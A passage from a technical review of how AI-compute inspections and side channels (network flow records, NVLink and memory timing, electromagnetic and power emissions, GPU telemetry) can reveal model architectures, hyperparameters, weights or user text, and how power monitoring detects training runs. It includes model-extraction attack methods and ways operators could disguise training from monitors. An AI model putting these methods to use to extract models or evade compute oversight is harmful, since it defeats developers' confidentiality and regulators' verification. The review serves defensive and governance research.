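But the same records would support further inferences that Jiang and colleagues had no reason to make. Suppose the labels on a 1,024-chip job show data-parallel groups of 16 chips and pipelines of 8 stages. If the job uses no other kind of parallelism between servers, each layer must be split over 1,024 / (16 × 8) = 8 chips, so the inspector learns the tensor-parallel setting without seeing the tensor-parallel traffic. The records also contain flow sizes, which LLMPrism uses mainly to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Adding up the gradient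 flows would give an estimate of the parameter count, and the step time would then give the batch size. Platform engineers already collect such records for routine maintenance, so nobody has to break into anything to do this.

### What a neighbour can learn from shared links

Security researchers have studied how much someone could learn with far less access, for example by renting a chip next to the target. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev et al., 2024) showed that a user with no special permissions could detect a neighbour's activity from congestion on NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez et al., 2025) is a fuller version of that work. The spy program repeatedly copies small amounts of data over a link and times each copy, since copies take longer when the neighbour is using the link. Where the driver allows it, the program also reads NVLink's traffic counters, which also count other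 users' traffic.

The researchers tried to identify which of 18 programs was running. Eight were molecular simulations, and ten trained neural networks, mostly small or well-known image models. They recorded each program 50 times, trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. On two chips in Google's cloud, the best F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications, was 97.78%. On eight chips it fell to 85.40%, and to 73.41% when the classifier used only timing. Random guessing would score about 6%.

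These results show that link traffic identifies a known program, but they come from two old generations of chips, and the classifier only had to choose from a list it had trained on. The researchers left extracting the hyperparameters of individual layers for future work. An inspector would not need to spy if the operator handed over the counters. Even slow counters could leak information. In a related test, a classifier that identified which of 50 cartoon characters a graphics program was drawing reached an F1 score above 40% with one reading per second, compared with 2% for guessing.

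A newer attack uses the computer's main memory, which several chips share. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a tenant on one chip times its own memory reads while a language model answers users on another chip. The tenant could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) and detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing scores 0.5. The attack failed against a widely used serving system when that system's traffic came in bursts. The attack reveals facts about users' requests, not about how the developer trained the model.

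An attacker with physical access can learn much more. *Hermes Attack* (2020) placed a recording device on the PCIe bus, which links a computer's main processor to its AI chip, and reconstructed the network's architecture, hyperparameters and parameters from the intercepted commands and data. The target was a finished model on a customer's own machine, a much simpler case than a training run across thousands of chips. LLMPrism is more relevant evidence for the links between servers.

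### When traffic exposes text

In a mixture of experts, the router selects experts based on the text, so its selections contain information about that text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much of the text these selections reveal. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in every layer. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model in passages of 32 tokens, recorded which experts each token used, and trained a second model to turn these selections back into text. On new passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that used one token's selections at a time recovered 63.1%.

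The selections contain plenty of information to identify a token. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Each layer chooses 4 experts out of 32, which allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the selections across all layers carry at most 206 bits per token, after accounting for some choices being more common than others.

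Nuriyev and Kulp start with a complete and correct list of expert selections and don't show how an attacker would obtain one. They suggest that an attacker might watch which chips become active, especially if each expert has its own chip. Ordinary flow records would probably not preserve the selections for individual tokens, because one exchange can combine many thousands of tokens. Liao and colleagues' micro-batches, for example, contained 32,768. A detailed packet recording of a lightly used inference service would be more dangerous. The decoder was also trained on examples from the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test longer passages systematically or measure the decoder's accuracy when some layers were missing. Random errors in the selections made it less accurate but did not eliminate the leak. They recommend that operators consider expert selections as sensitive as the text itself,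 which would mean keeping them out of any log an inspector receives.

### Whether encryption helps

Encryption protects the contents of messages. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode encrypts the data and commands sent to the GPU and the NVLink traffic between GPUs. This should defeat an attack like Hermes, which has to read the commands. Anyone who copied the traffic without the key would also be unable to read the weights and training data in it.

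Encryption does much less to protect the parallelism strategy or the model's size. LLMPrism uses only addresses, sizes and times, so it should work equally well on encrypted messages if those remain visible. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes a similar attack on small devices that uses only the memory addresses on the bus and can work even when the data is encrypted. Expert selections may also remain exposed if each expert has its own chip and a token's messages travel separately, because the destination then identifies the expert.

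An operator would have to pad messages to a common length to hide their sizes, and send dummy data between the real bursts to hide their rhythm. Both would use bandwidth that training needs. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest similar padding for the workloads of a model's experts but leave its overhead to future research. Endpoints are even harder to hide from anyone who monitors the switches, because a switch needs an address to deliver a message.

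## Laboratory attacks using power and electromagnetic emissions

Encryption protects data moving between chips, but a chip has to decrypt the data before calculating with it. The calculations draw electric current, which produces magnetic fields and radio waves outside the chip. Security researchers have used the current and these emissions, known as side channels, to recover cryptographic keys since the 1990s and more recently to study neural networks. An inspector with a suitable sensor might therefore learn something about a model without reading any logs.

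### Why layers appear in the signal

A chip uses more energy when more of its transistors switch. Multiplying two large matrices keeps most of the arithmetic circuits busy, while other operations spend more time waiting for memory. Each kind of operation therefore has its own pattern of current. The chip usually finishes one operation before it starts the next, and the current drops sharply in the short pause between them. These drops divide a recording of the current into segments that follow the order of the operations in the network's layers. On a busy chip, a wider layer produces a longer segment.

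The magnetic field around a power cable follows the current closely but fades within a short distance. Radio emissions travel further. The memory clock and voltage regulators on a graphics card constantly emit radio waves, and the strength of these waves changes when the chip reads from or writes to memory. In simplified form,

$$s_{\text{received}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \times s_{\text{model}}(t)$$

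where the carrier is the steady wave and $s_{\text{model}}$ is the pattern of memory use. AM radio carries sound in the same way.

The segments of a model's computation are easy to see on a small device. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded signals from a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The recording of one generated token shows the model looking up the previous token, passing through 16 layers in turn, then scoring every possible next token. Someone who didn't know the number of layers could have counted them. But the probe sat directly against the board behind the processor, and the researchers had fixed the processor's clock speed to keep the signal steady.

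### From microcontrollers to graphics cards

Most attacks on a model's architecture follow the same method. The attacker gets hardware like the target's, runs many networks whose layers they know, and records the emissions. They use these recordings to train a neural network that labels each moment of a recording with a type of layer. They can then apply this classifier to a recording of an unknown network.

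*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), a preprint that appeared at a security conference in 2019, describes an early attack on small networks running on a microcontroller, the kind of processor found in household appliances. The attack recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions and the weights. A microcontroller's signal is fairly easy to interpret because the processor does only a little work at a time, whereas an AI chip does thousands of calculations at once.

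*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to graphics cards, using a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of the card's power cable. One neural network identified the sequence of operations in the target model, and others then estimated the dimensions of each layer. A final calculation adjusted these estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The method worked on networks as deep as ResNet-101, an image-recognition model with 101 layers.

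The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the numbers in the calculation. A learning rate is one of those numbers, so this type of attack should not reveal it. The attacker also had to submit a batch of inputs to the model themselves. According to the abstract of the version Maia and colleagues published in 2022, the attacker knows the size of each input and the number of inputs in the batch.

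### ModelSpy

*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a system called ModelSpy. It uses an antenna and a radio receiver placed outside the computer, which together fit in a 20-litre backpack. The attacker doesn't need to submit inputs or know the batch size.

A recogniser needs many labelled examples, and labelling radio recordings is slow. Xiao and colleagues therefore used profiling software, which logs a card's memory use and exactly when each layer starts. Memory use resembles the radio signal closely enough that they could train the recogniser mostly on these logs, then adjust it with a smaller set of radio recordings. Of the study's 141,000 trials, 115,000 are memory logs and 26,000 are radio recordings. They tested the recogniser on half of the radio recordings, covering 260 networks it had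 not seen, on five consumer cards. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds.

ModelSpy labelled the layer correctly for 97.6% of the moments in a recording, a measure that gives long layers more weight than short ones. A stricter measure counts the corrections needed to turn the recovered sequence of layers into the true one. ModelSpy's sequences needed about one correction for every seven layers, and one for every five for ResNet-101. The method of Maia and colleagues, retrained on the same recordings, produced sequences that needed about one for every two.

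The 94.0% accuracy on "hyperparameters" refers to layer dimensions, such as the hidden width or the number of attention heads. ModelSpy did not attempt to recover training settings such as the learning rate. The reconstructed designs were still useful, because reconstructions of four image networks, trained on the original data with the original settings, differed in accuracy from the originals by less than one percentage point.

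Several further tests on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, show how much the results depend on the conditions:

| Condition | Moments labelled correctly | Layer dimensions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test at 1 metre | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| At 5 metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| At 7 metres | 42.3% | Not stated |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
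| Recogniser trained on a newer card, the RTX 4060 Ti | 60.3% | 63.4% |
| Recogniser trained on PyTorch, network run in TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

Xiao and colleagues reported a working range of 6 metres, and a preliminary test with a dish antenna succeeded from more than 10 metres. Distance and walls hindered the attack less than unfamiliar hardware or software did. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used AI programming libraries, compute the same layer differently, but a recogniser trained on both labelled at least 95% of moments correctly with either one.

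There is less evidence on transformers. ModelSpy worked well on variants of BERT, an early language model, where its output needed about one correction for every eleven layers. For Llama and a model labelled ChatGPT, Xiao and colleagues show visible patterns in the signals but don't report recovering either architecture.

ModelSpy also recognises only the types and sizes of layers in its training examples. It can handle a new arrangement of familiar layers, but the researchers say that unconventional designs are difficult to extract. This limits what a rival could gain, because a developer's most valuable architectural secret may well be a new kind of layer. An expert looking at the recording might notice an unfamiliar segment but be unable to tell what it did.

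### Whether emissions can reveal the weights

Recovering weights requires a much finer signal. Attackers use correlation power analysis, a method cryptographers developed to find keys. They record the signal while the chip processes many known inputs. For each guess at a weight, they calculate the results it would produce. From these, they predict how many bits would flip in the chip's registers, which store the results, and therefore how much energy the chip would use. The guess whose predictions best match the recordings is probably right. The attackers then move on to the next weight.

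In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this method on tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern AI chips. Their main target was a two-layer image network on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras. With a probe just above the chip, they recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. An earlier attack relied on predicting the energy use of a single thread, or stream of instructions. But a graphics chip runs threads in groups of 32, so Horvath and colleagues predicted the energy use of a whole group. This cut the number of recordings needed per weight from millions to an average of 100,000 or 300,000 (the paper gives both figures). For one weight, they reduced the number to just over 10,000 by combining data from three moments when the chip used it.

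The researchers also tested a larger card, an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, with an antenna up to a metre away. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, and larger batches took visibly longer. To test whether the weights leaked too, they assumed they already knew the first seven weights in a group and looked for the eighth. After 2 million recordings through a pane of glass, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates in three tests.

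That is evidence of a leak, but the model has about a billion weights, and Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the leak is not yet practical. They call this kind of measurement "far field", which suggests more distance than the term requires. By the standard formula they use, the far field of a source the size of this chip begins about one centimetre away.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, argue that such results say little about stealing a whole model. Three of them also worked on *Kraken*. They simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free recordings who already knew the architecture, and counted how many recordings it took to build a copy as accurate as the original:

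| Target | Layers | Noise-free recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher (exact key) | 1, for comparison | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

These figures are for approximate copies. Even 150,000 recordings weren't enough for an exact copy of the small network.

Rounding makes it harder for an attacker to recover a network's weights. AI chips often use 16-bit numbers with limited precision, so when a chip adds up a long series of products, two neighbouring guesses for a weight often lead to the same rounded sum. Networks also discard information from layer to layer, so different inputs produce similar values in the deeper layers. The attacker needs variation in those values to tell guesses apart. Some earlier attacks were not tested against this problem because they targeted networks with random weights,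 whose deeper layers behave differently from those of a trained network.

Realistic noise makes the attack far harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise level in the earlier attack on a Jetson board and added that much noise to their simulation. With 12.24 million recordings, the simulated attacker recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.7% of the second layer's.

The two papers agree that weights leak but disagree about what makes a full model hard to extract. Horvath and colleagues attribute the difficulty largely to the computing power needed to work out every weight. They suggest that an attacker could instead target a fine-tuned public model, in which the developer has changed only a small set of weights. Qaiss and colleagues think that better sensors and more recordings are unlikely to be enough, and that full extraction will need new methods.

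For large models, Qaiss and colleagues have the stronger case, since they tested whole trained networks and let early mistakes affect later guesses. In the *Kraken* test on Llama, by contrast, the researchers supplied the preceding weights. But a simulation may miss signals that a real chip emits. The first *Kraken* target also used 8-bit integers, and Qaiss and colleagues accept that integer arithmetic may make extraction easier.

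Weights change after every training step, so an attacker can't collect thousands of recordings of the same weights, an obstacle that neither paper tests. The operator of a site that only trains models therefore has much less reason to worry about its weights than about its architecture. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence on architecture.

### From one graphics card to a data centre

None of these experiments used a data-centre chip, a training run or a model spread over several chips, so applying their results to an inspected site is an extrapolation.

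In a hall with thousands of chips, an antenna would pick up a mixture of signals. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the chips, but leave this to future work. A single Wi-Fi access point reduced ModelSpy's accuracy, so a hall full of similar chips could plausibly defeat it. A sensor on one server's power cable would avoid most of the mixing. Tensor-parallel chips also work on the same layer at the same time, so their signals could reinforce each other instead of interfering.

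An attacker may not need to see every chip, because a large language model repeats nearly the same layer many times. In Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, each chip held parts of about eight of the 126 layers. A good recording of one chip could in principle show the repeated pattern and suggest a layer's dimensions. But each chip did only an eighth of the work in a layer, so an attacker who didn't know the tensor-parallel setting would underestimate the layer's size. The attacker would also need the number of pipeline stages to work out that the model has 126 layers, but network flow records could reveal both that number and the tensor-parallel setting.

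All the experiments recorded inference on finished models. Training adds the backward pass, recomputation and pauses while chips exchange data, so a recogniser would need new examples, which an attacker with similar hardware could make. Training also repeats almost the same work for weeks, so the attacker could average recordings of many steps. Averaging 10,000 steps would cut random noise by a factor of 100 and take about 17 hours at Llama's six seconds per step. However, the attacker would have to align the recordings very precisely, and averaging would not remove the signals of other chips in the same job, because they repeat on the same schedule.

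There is at least some measured evidence that unfamiliar hardware and software make these attacks less accurate. ModelSpy lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy when its recogniser was applied to the other programming library, and a little more when the recogniser came from the newer card. Large developers often write their own low-level routines, which an attacker can't download to make training examples. NVIDIA's data-centre chips also use a different kind of memory from its consumer cards, and the ModelSpy signal comes largely from memory. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), adds that mixed number formats, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling all make the signals less predictable.

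**Instruments.** Whether an inspector could attempt any of this depends on the inspection rules. Baker and colleagues' proposal includes analog sensors for power and electromagnetic emissions, and the danger to the operator depends on how fast those sensors are. In the Llama run, each chip processed 16 sequences per step through about eight layers, which makes 128 forward passes through a layer and as many backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the forward pass through one layer takes about 16 milliseconds:

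$$\frac{6 \text{ seconds}}{128 \times 3} \approx 0.016 \text{ seconds}$$

ModelSpy's recogniser used 10,000 readings per second, which would give about 160 readings for each of these passes. A sensor taking one reading per second would blur dozens of passes together and lose the individual layers, although the six-second rhythm of the steps might remain. The same choice of sampling speed arises for probes that only need to classify workloads, and for attacks that use the chip's own power readings instead of an external sensor.

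### Neighbours in shared buildings

Tenants and technicians, as well as inspectors, might get close to the machines. In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in the same building. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant. Landlords rarely advertise who else is in the building, and local contractors, who often work there only briefly, frequently swap servers. A tenant or technician could plant a device near a competitor's rack or replace a component with an altered one.

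Shah, a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman, a law student and former government AI engineer, make a policy argument and report no case in which a neighbour recovered a model from emissions. A spy one rack away would be well within ModelSpy's range, but its tests used a single desktop computer in an ordinary room. The commentary is better evidence that a spy could get close enough than that the attack would work from there.

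A neighbouring tenant could hide a receiver in its own rack and leave it running for months, while an inspector comes for a limited time and usually under escort. An operator that rents space in a shared building therefore already faces some of this risk without any inspection. Current rules offer little protection. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead.

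### Countermeasures and their cost

The studies here propose several ways to reduce emissions or hide their meaning, but none of them measures what this would cost an operator.

Metal shielding is the simplest defense. Horvath and colleagues expect it to prevent attacks from a distance, though they didn't test it. It wouldn't slow the chips, but it would have to leave room for cables and cooling. Shielding in the outer walls would keep emissions from a receiver in the next room, but not from one used by an inspector in the hall or a tenant on the same floor.

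In masking, the chip combines each secret value with random numbers so that its energy use no longer depends directly on the secret, then removes the random part later. A related method, shuffling, randomizes the order of the calculations. Horvath and colleagues say that both could seriously hinder attackers from extracting weights, although attackers have beaten masking in cryptography by combining several moments of the signal. Masking would do much less to hide the architecture, because the layers remain and each still takes time in proportion to its size.

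Added noise can also hide the architecture. So far, researchers have measured only how much it hinders the attacker. The Wi-Fi access point a metre away reduced ModelSpy's accuracy in identifying layers by about nine percentage points. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, doubling a low level of noise raised the number of recordings needed for the small network from about 200,000 to 400,000. When the noise was doubled again, even 800,000 recordings were not enough. But deliberately jamming the 5 to 6 gigahertz band that ModelSpy monitors would also disrupt Wi-Fi.

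An operator could instead run dummy calculations alongside the real ones. Xiao and colleagues warn that this can make inference much slower, but give no figure. For a training run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, every 1% of extra work would take about 308,000 chip-hours. The dummy calculations would also make the inspection harder, because an inspector looking for undeclared computation would have to check that they were really dummies.

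## Power and telemetry monitoring proposed for inspections

The attacks in the previous section relied on sensors that take thousands of readings per second or more. Many proposals for monitoring AI sites would use much slower readings, such as each chip's power draw once a second. Supporters argue that these slower readings can show whether chips are training a model without exposing the developer's secrets. Three studies from 2026 provide good evidence that power readings can detect training. None set out to measure how much of the training recipe the same readings reveal, but there are good reasons to think they reveal some of it.

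### Detecting training

Training has a recognisable power pattern. The chips draw less power while they exchange gradients at the end of each step, so the power draw of a large run shows how often it completes a step. Power draw during inference is usually less regular.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the readings that NVIDIA chips already provide through NVML. Once a second, they recorded nine values:

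- how busy the chip and its memory were
- the amount of memory in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data rates to and from the main computer

The researchers collected about 1,400 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs included training, inference and other work such as rendering and scientific simulation. A classifier labelled each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not, with 98.2% accuracy. It mislabelled about 3% of the non-training stretches as training. When the researchers trained it on eight chip models and tested it on ordinary workloads on the ninth, its accuracy was always above 99%. But no run used more than eight chips, while an inspector would be looking for runs on thousands.

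The operator's software could falsify NVML readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which produces a short, deep dip in power.

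This probe took 10 million readings per second, and the classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. Even that reduced rate, about 39,000 per second, is well above the 10,000 that ModelSpy needed to recognise a network's layers from radio emissions. Maia and colleagues had also recovered architectures with a magnetic sensor beside a graphics card's power cable, in much the same place as this probe. An operator would therefore have good reason to refuse such a probe unless something prevented the inspector from keeping the raw recordings.

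Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a whole facility's power supply would be enough. They had no measurements from such a facility, so they simulated one. One large job accounted for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to tell whether the large job was training or inference. It looks for the iteration cadence in three steps:

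1. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz).
3. It searches for a frequency that stands out in frame after frame. The frequency may drift slowly, because an overheating chip or a congested link can change the step time.

The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This requires a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second.

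The simulated training load is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference load themselves and have not checked it against real data. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector would raise more false alarms. In all three studies, an operator who deliberately disguises training can lower the detection rate, though doing so often slows training or requires extra computation.

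### When the inspector needs more than power readings

False alarms matter to an operator who wants to keep secrets. A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that does only inference. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining a whole day's windows into one test, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

A real site may have other sources of regular power changes. On one A100, the chip's power management made its power draw oscillate at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Large batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation, might also look like training. To clear up a false alarm, the operator would probably have to show the inspector something more detailed, perhaps the scheduler log or the code. A monitor that collects only power readings could therefore still lead the operator to disclose much more sensitive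 records.

Detecting training also doesn't show whether it exceeds a compute limit. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how well a machine's total energy use can put an upper limit on the computation it did. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, none of which an external meter can measure. From measurements on A100 chips, they calculated the most undeclared work that a power record might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in that period using the declared number format.

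Under much stricter conditions, including a re-run of the declared work, that figure fell to 0.059. The inspector could then estimate the amount of computation much more accurately. But whoever does the re-run needs the operator's code and settings, so the operator would have to disclose most of the training recipe to somebody.

The same uncertainty gives the operator some protection, because an inspector who tried to calculate a model's size from energy use alone would have to guess the energy per operation. If the operator is honest and the hardware is known, that guess would probably be much more accurate than the worst case suggests, but chip-hours would usually be a better starting point for the estimate.

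### Recognising architectures from slow readings

In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues showed that quite slow readings can reveal something about a model's architecture. They considered a spy who rents part of an NVIDIA chip in a cloud data centre. These chips can be divided between several tenants, but each tenant can read the power and temperature of the whole chip without special permissions. An inspector with NVML access would have the same two readings and several others.

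The researchers ran transformer models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre chip, and took about seven readings per second. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, trained a neural network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The network had to identify a model's family, number of layers or number of attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention mechanism).

| Models | What the network had to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the most common answer |
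|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine language models built for the study | Attention heads | 4 | 100% | 44% |
| Those with 8 heads, and those with 32 | Layers | 2 in each group | 100% | 50% |
| Those with 16 heads | Layers | 4 | 96.25% | 25% |
| Eight public language models | Family | 4 | 89% on average, 95% at best | 50% |
| Public models in the T5 family | Attention heads | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Public language models from Meta | Layers | 2 | 100% | 50% |
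| Eight public vision models | Family | 4 | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best | 37.5% |
| Public vision models from one developer | Attention heads | 2 or 3 | 100% | 50% or 33% |

The last column is calculated from the number of models in each group. It shows that some of the perfect scores were less impressive than they sound. For Meta's language models, for example, the network only had to tell a 12-layer model from a 24-layer one.

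The accuracy stayed fairly high when other programs ran on the same chip. With one program in the background, the network identified the family of the public language models with 89.25% average accuracy.

In every test, the network chose from a list of models it had already seen. It would have assigned an unlisted 40-layer model to one of the listed sizes. Larger models also drew more power in these tests, so the network may have relied largely on a rough measure of size. The results show that an inspector might recognise a known open model or place a new one in a broad size range, but not that an inspector could reconstruct an unfamiliar architecture.

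Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried to show that the leaked details are useful. They built a substitute with the same numbers of layers and heads as a public translation model, and its translations closely matched those of the original. But they don't report comparing it with a substitute that had the wrong number of layers, so it is unclear how much the leaked details helped.

All of this concerns trained models running inference on one chip. The study didn't record any training or try to recover a batch size or learning rate.

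When the researchers reported the leak to NVIDIA, the company replied that users should disable telemetry in more security-sensitive settings, such as confidential computing and chips shared between tenants. It also said it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The advice to disable telemetry conflicts with the monitoring that Rahman and Tajdari propose, which depends on the chips always providing these readings.

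The conflict may be partly avoidable. NVIDIA was responding to an attack by one tenant on another sharing the same chip, and a site could in principle hide telemetry from its tenants while sending it to an inspector. But the inspector could still make the same inferences.

### What the rhythm of training reveals

Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry "privacy-preserving" because it observes physical effects without access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. The claim is convincing for weights and data. A modern chip can do hundreds of trillions of operations between two readings, so the effect of any single weight is lost. Horvath and colleagues needed more than 10,000 recordings to recover one weight, even with a probe just above the chip.

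The claim is much weaker for hyperparameters, because an inspector may be able to calculate them without direct access. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from inference partly by looking for repeating patterns in the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues' detector relies entirely on such patterns. Kimpson and colleagues note that how often the patterns repeat can differ between runs because of model size, batch size, parallelism strategy, network and hardware. The patterns that make training detectable therefore also carry information about how it was configured.

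Let $f$ be the cadence in steps per second. The step-time formula from the earlier section on calculations then gives

$$N \times B \approx \frac{n \times P \times u}{6 \times f}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the batch size in tokens and $n \times P \times u$ the combined speed that the chips achieve. Suppose an inspector finds a cadence of 1 Hz at a site where 10,000 chips work on one dense model, each achieving 400 teraFLOP/s. The product of parameters and batch size is about 6.7 × 10^17. This would fit a model with 70 billion parameters and 9.5 million tokens per batch, or one with 405 billion parameters and 1.6 million tokens per batch.

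Assumptions about the run would cause more error than the cadence measurement. The detector's frequency steps are 0.0625 Hz apart, which is about 6% at this cadence, and longer frames would make them finer. A guess at the utilisation of a well-tuned run could easily be off by more than 6%. Recomputation or a mixture-of-experts model would cause larger errors, as in the other calculations.

Multiplying the cadence by the active time also gives the number of training steps, with no need to guess the utilisation or the type of model.

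An inspector who knows the model's size from a checkpoint or from gradient traffic can solve the formula for the batch size. Without those records, the inspector can still estimate it roughly. For Llama 3.1 405B, total compute and a guess of 20 to 200 tokens per parameter give a model size of 180 to 560 billion parameters. Adding the step time gives a batch of about 12 to 36 million tokens, and Meta used 16 million. This estimate requires only the number of chips, their achieved speed, the length of the run and the step time. An inspector enforcing a compute limit would need the first three anyway.

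### Whether the detector would see a run like Llama's

In the simulations, training had a cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, or one step every 0.67 to 2 seconds. The calculated step time for most of the Llama run is about six seconds, far outside this range. The next table assumes that Meta used 16,384 chips at a constant speed throughout the main part of the run.

| Tokens per batch | Step time | Cadence | Position relative to the simulation |
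|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.5 seconds | 0.67 Hz | Within the assumed training range |
| 8 million | 3 seconds | 0.34 Hz | Below the training range, just inside the search range |
| 16 million | 6 seconds | 0.17 Hz | Below both ranges |

The 96% detection rate may therefore not apply to runs with such long steps. The OPT-175B run was even slower, at about 19 seconds per step. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they do not test this.

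Longer training steps are easier to measure from infrequent readings. An observer generally needs more than two readings per cycle to identify a rhythm. One reading per second is too slow for a cadence of 1 Hz, so the simulated detector needed a faster meter. But the same rate gives six readings per Llama step, so the one-second telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari recorded might be enough to measure the step time of a very large run.

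It might also show when the developer changed the batch size. If the number of chips stayed the same, the second doubling of Llama's batch would have appeared as a drop in cadence from 0.34 to 0.17 Hz.

An inspector could also mistake a multiple of the training-step frequency for the frequency itself. Power rises and falls abruptly during each step, which produces weaker signals at these multiples. For Llama, the signal at three times the step frequency would be at about 0.5 Hz, inside the detector's search range. An inspector who mistook it for the step frequency would estimate a step time of two seconds, and the estimated product of parameters and batch size would be three times too small. Checking for a signal at lower frequencies would probably expose the mistake.

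### Other clues in the telemetry

NVML readings come from individual chips, so they could reveal details that a facility meter can't. Readings from chips working on the same model rise and fall together, so an inspector could use them to group the chips by job and count them, even if the operator had removed the chip counts from the scheduler log. Two jobs whose readings rise and fall at similar intervals might be hard to tell apart.

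The amount of memory in use on a chip gives an upper bound on how much of a model that chip holds. For a small model on one server, this bound could be quite informative about the model's size. In a large run, the same memory also holds intermediate results and the optimizer's values, and many chips hold copies of the same parameters, so the bound could be far above the model's real size.

A fast probe might provide a separate estimate of the model's size. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit the speed of the optimizer update, because the chip has to read and write a value for every parameter it changes. If so, the power dip during the update should last longer for models with more parameters. An inspector could combine this size estimate with the step time to estimate the batch size without a checkpoint. But large runs often divide the update among many chips, which makes it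 much shorter, so the inspector would need to know how the operator divided it.

As with the earlier calculations, none of these readings should directly reveal the learning rate or the data mix.

### The dispute over privacy

Researchers who support monitoring describe the same leakage in different ways. Gargiulo and Kulp call NVML telemetry privacy-preserving, although they cite attacks that recovered neural-network architectures from physical signals. They don't use the term for their own probe. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues cite several such attacks, including *Energon*, as a reason for optimism about verification. If outsiders can recover architectures and hyperparameters from these signals, inspectors may be able to learn what a chip is doing.

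The disagreement is partly about what counts as private. Slow telemetry doesn't seem to reveal weights, training data or the learning rate, but it probably can reveal the number of steps, the product of model size and batch size, and the timing of large changes in batch size. This could harm an operator that keeps its model size and batch size secret quite a lot, but would do little harm to one that has already published them.

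So far, this conclusion rests mostly on arithmetic. The three detection studies measured how well a classifier recognises training, and *Energon* measured how well one recognises a model's architecture during inference. None of the four tested whether a training recipe can be recovered from the kind of readings an inspector would collect.

Researchers could start to fill this gap with Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, which are all public and cover training and inference on models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. They could test whether a classifier can estimate the size of a model it wasn't trained on. The recordings cover only one chip, so they couldn't show whether telemetry reveals a parallelism strategy.

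### Measured power from larger systems

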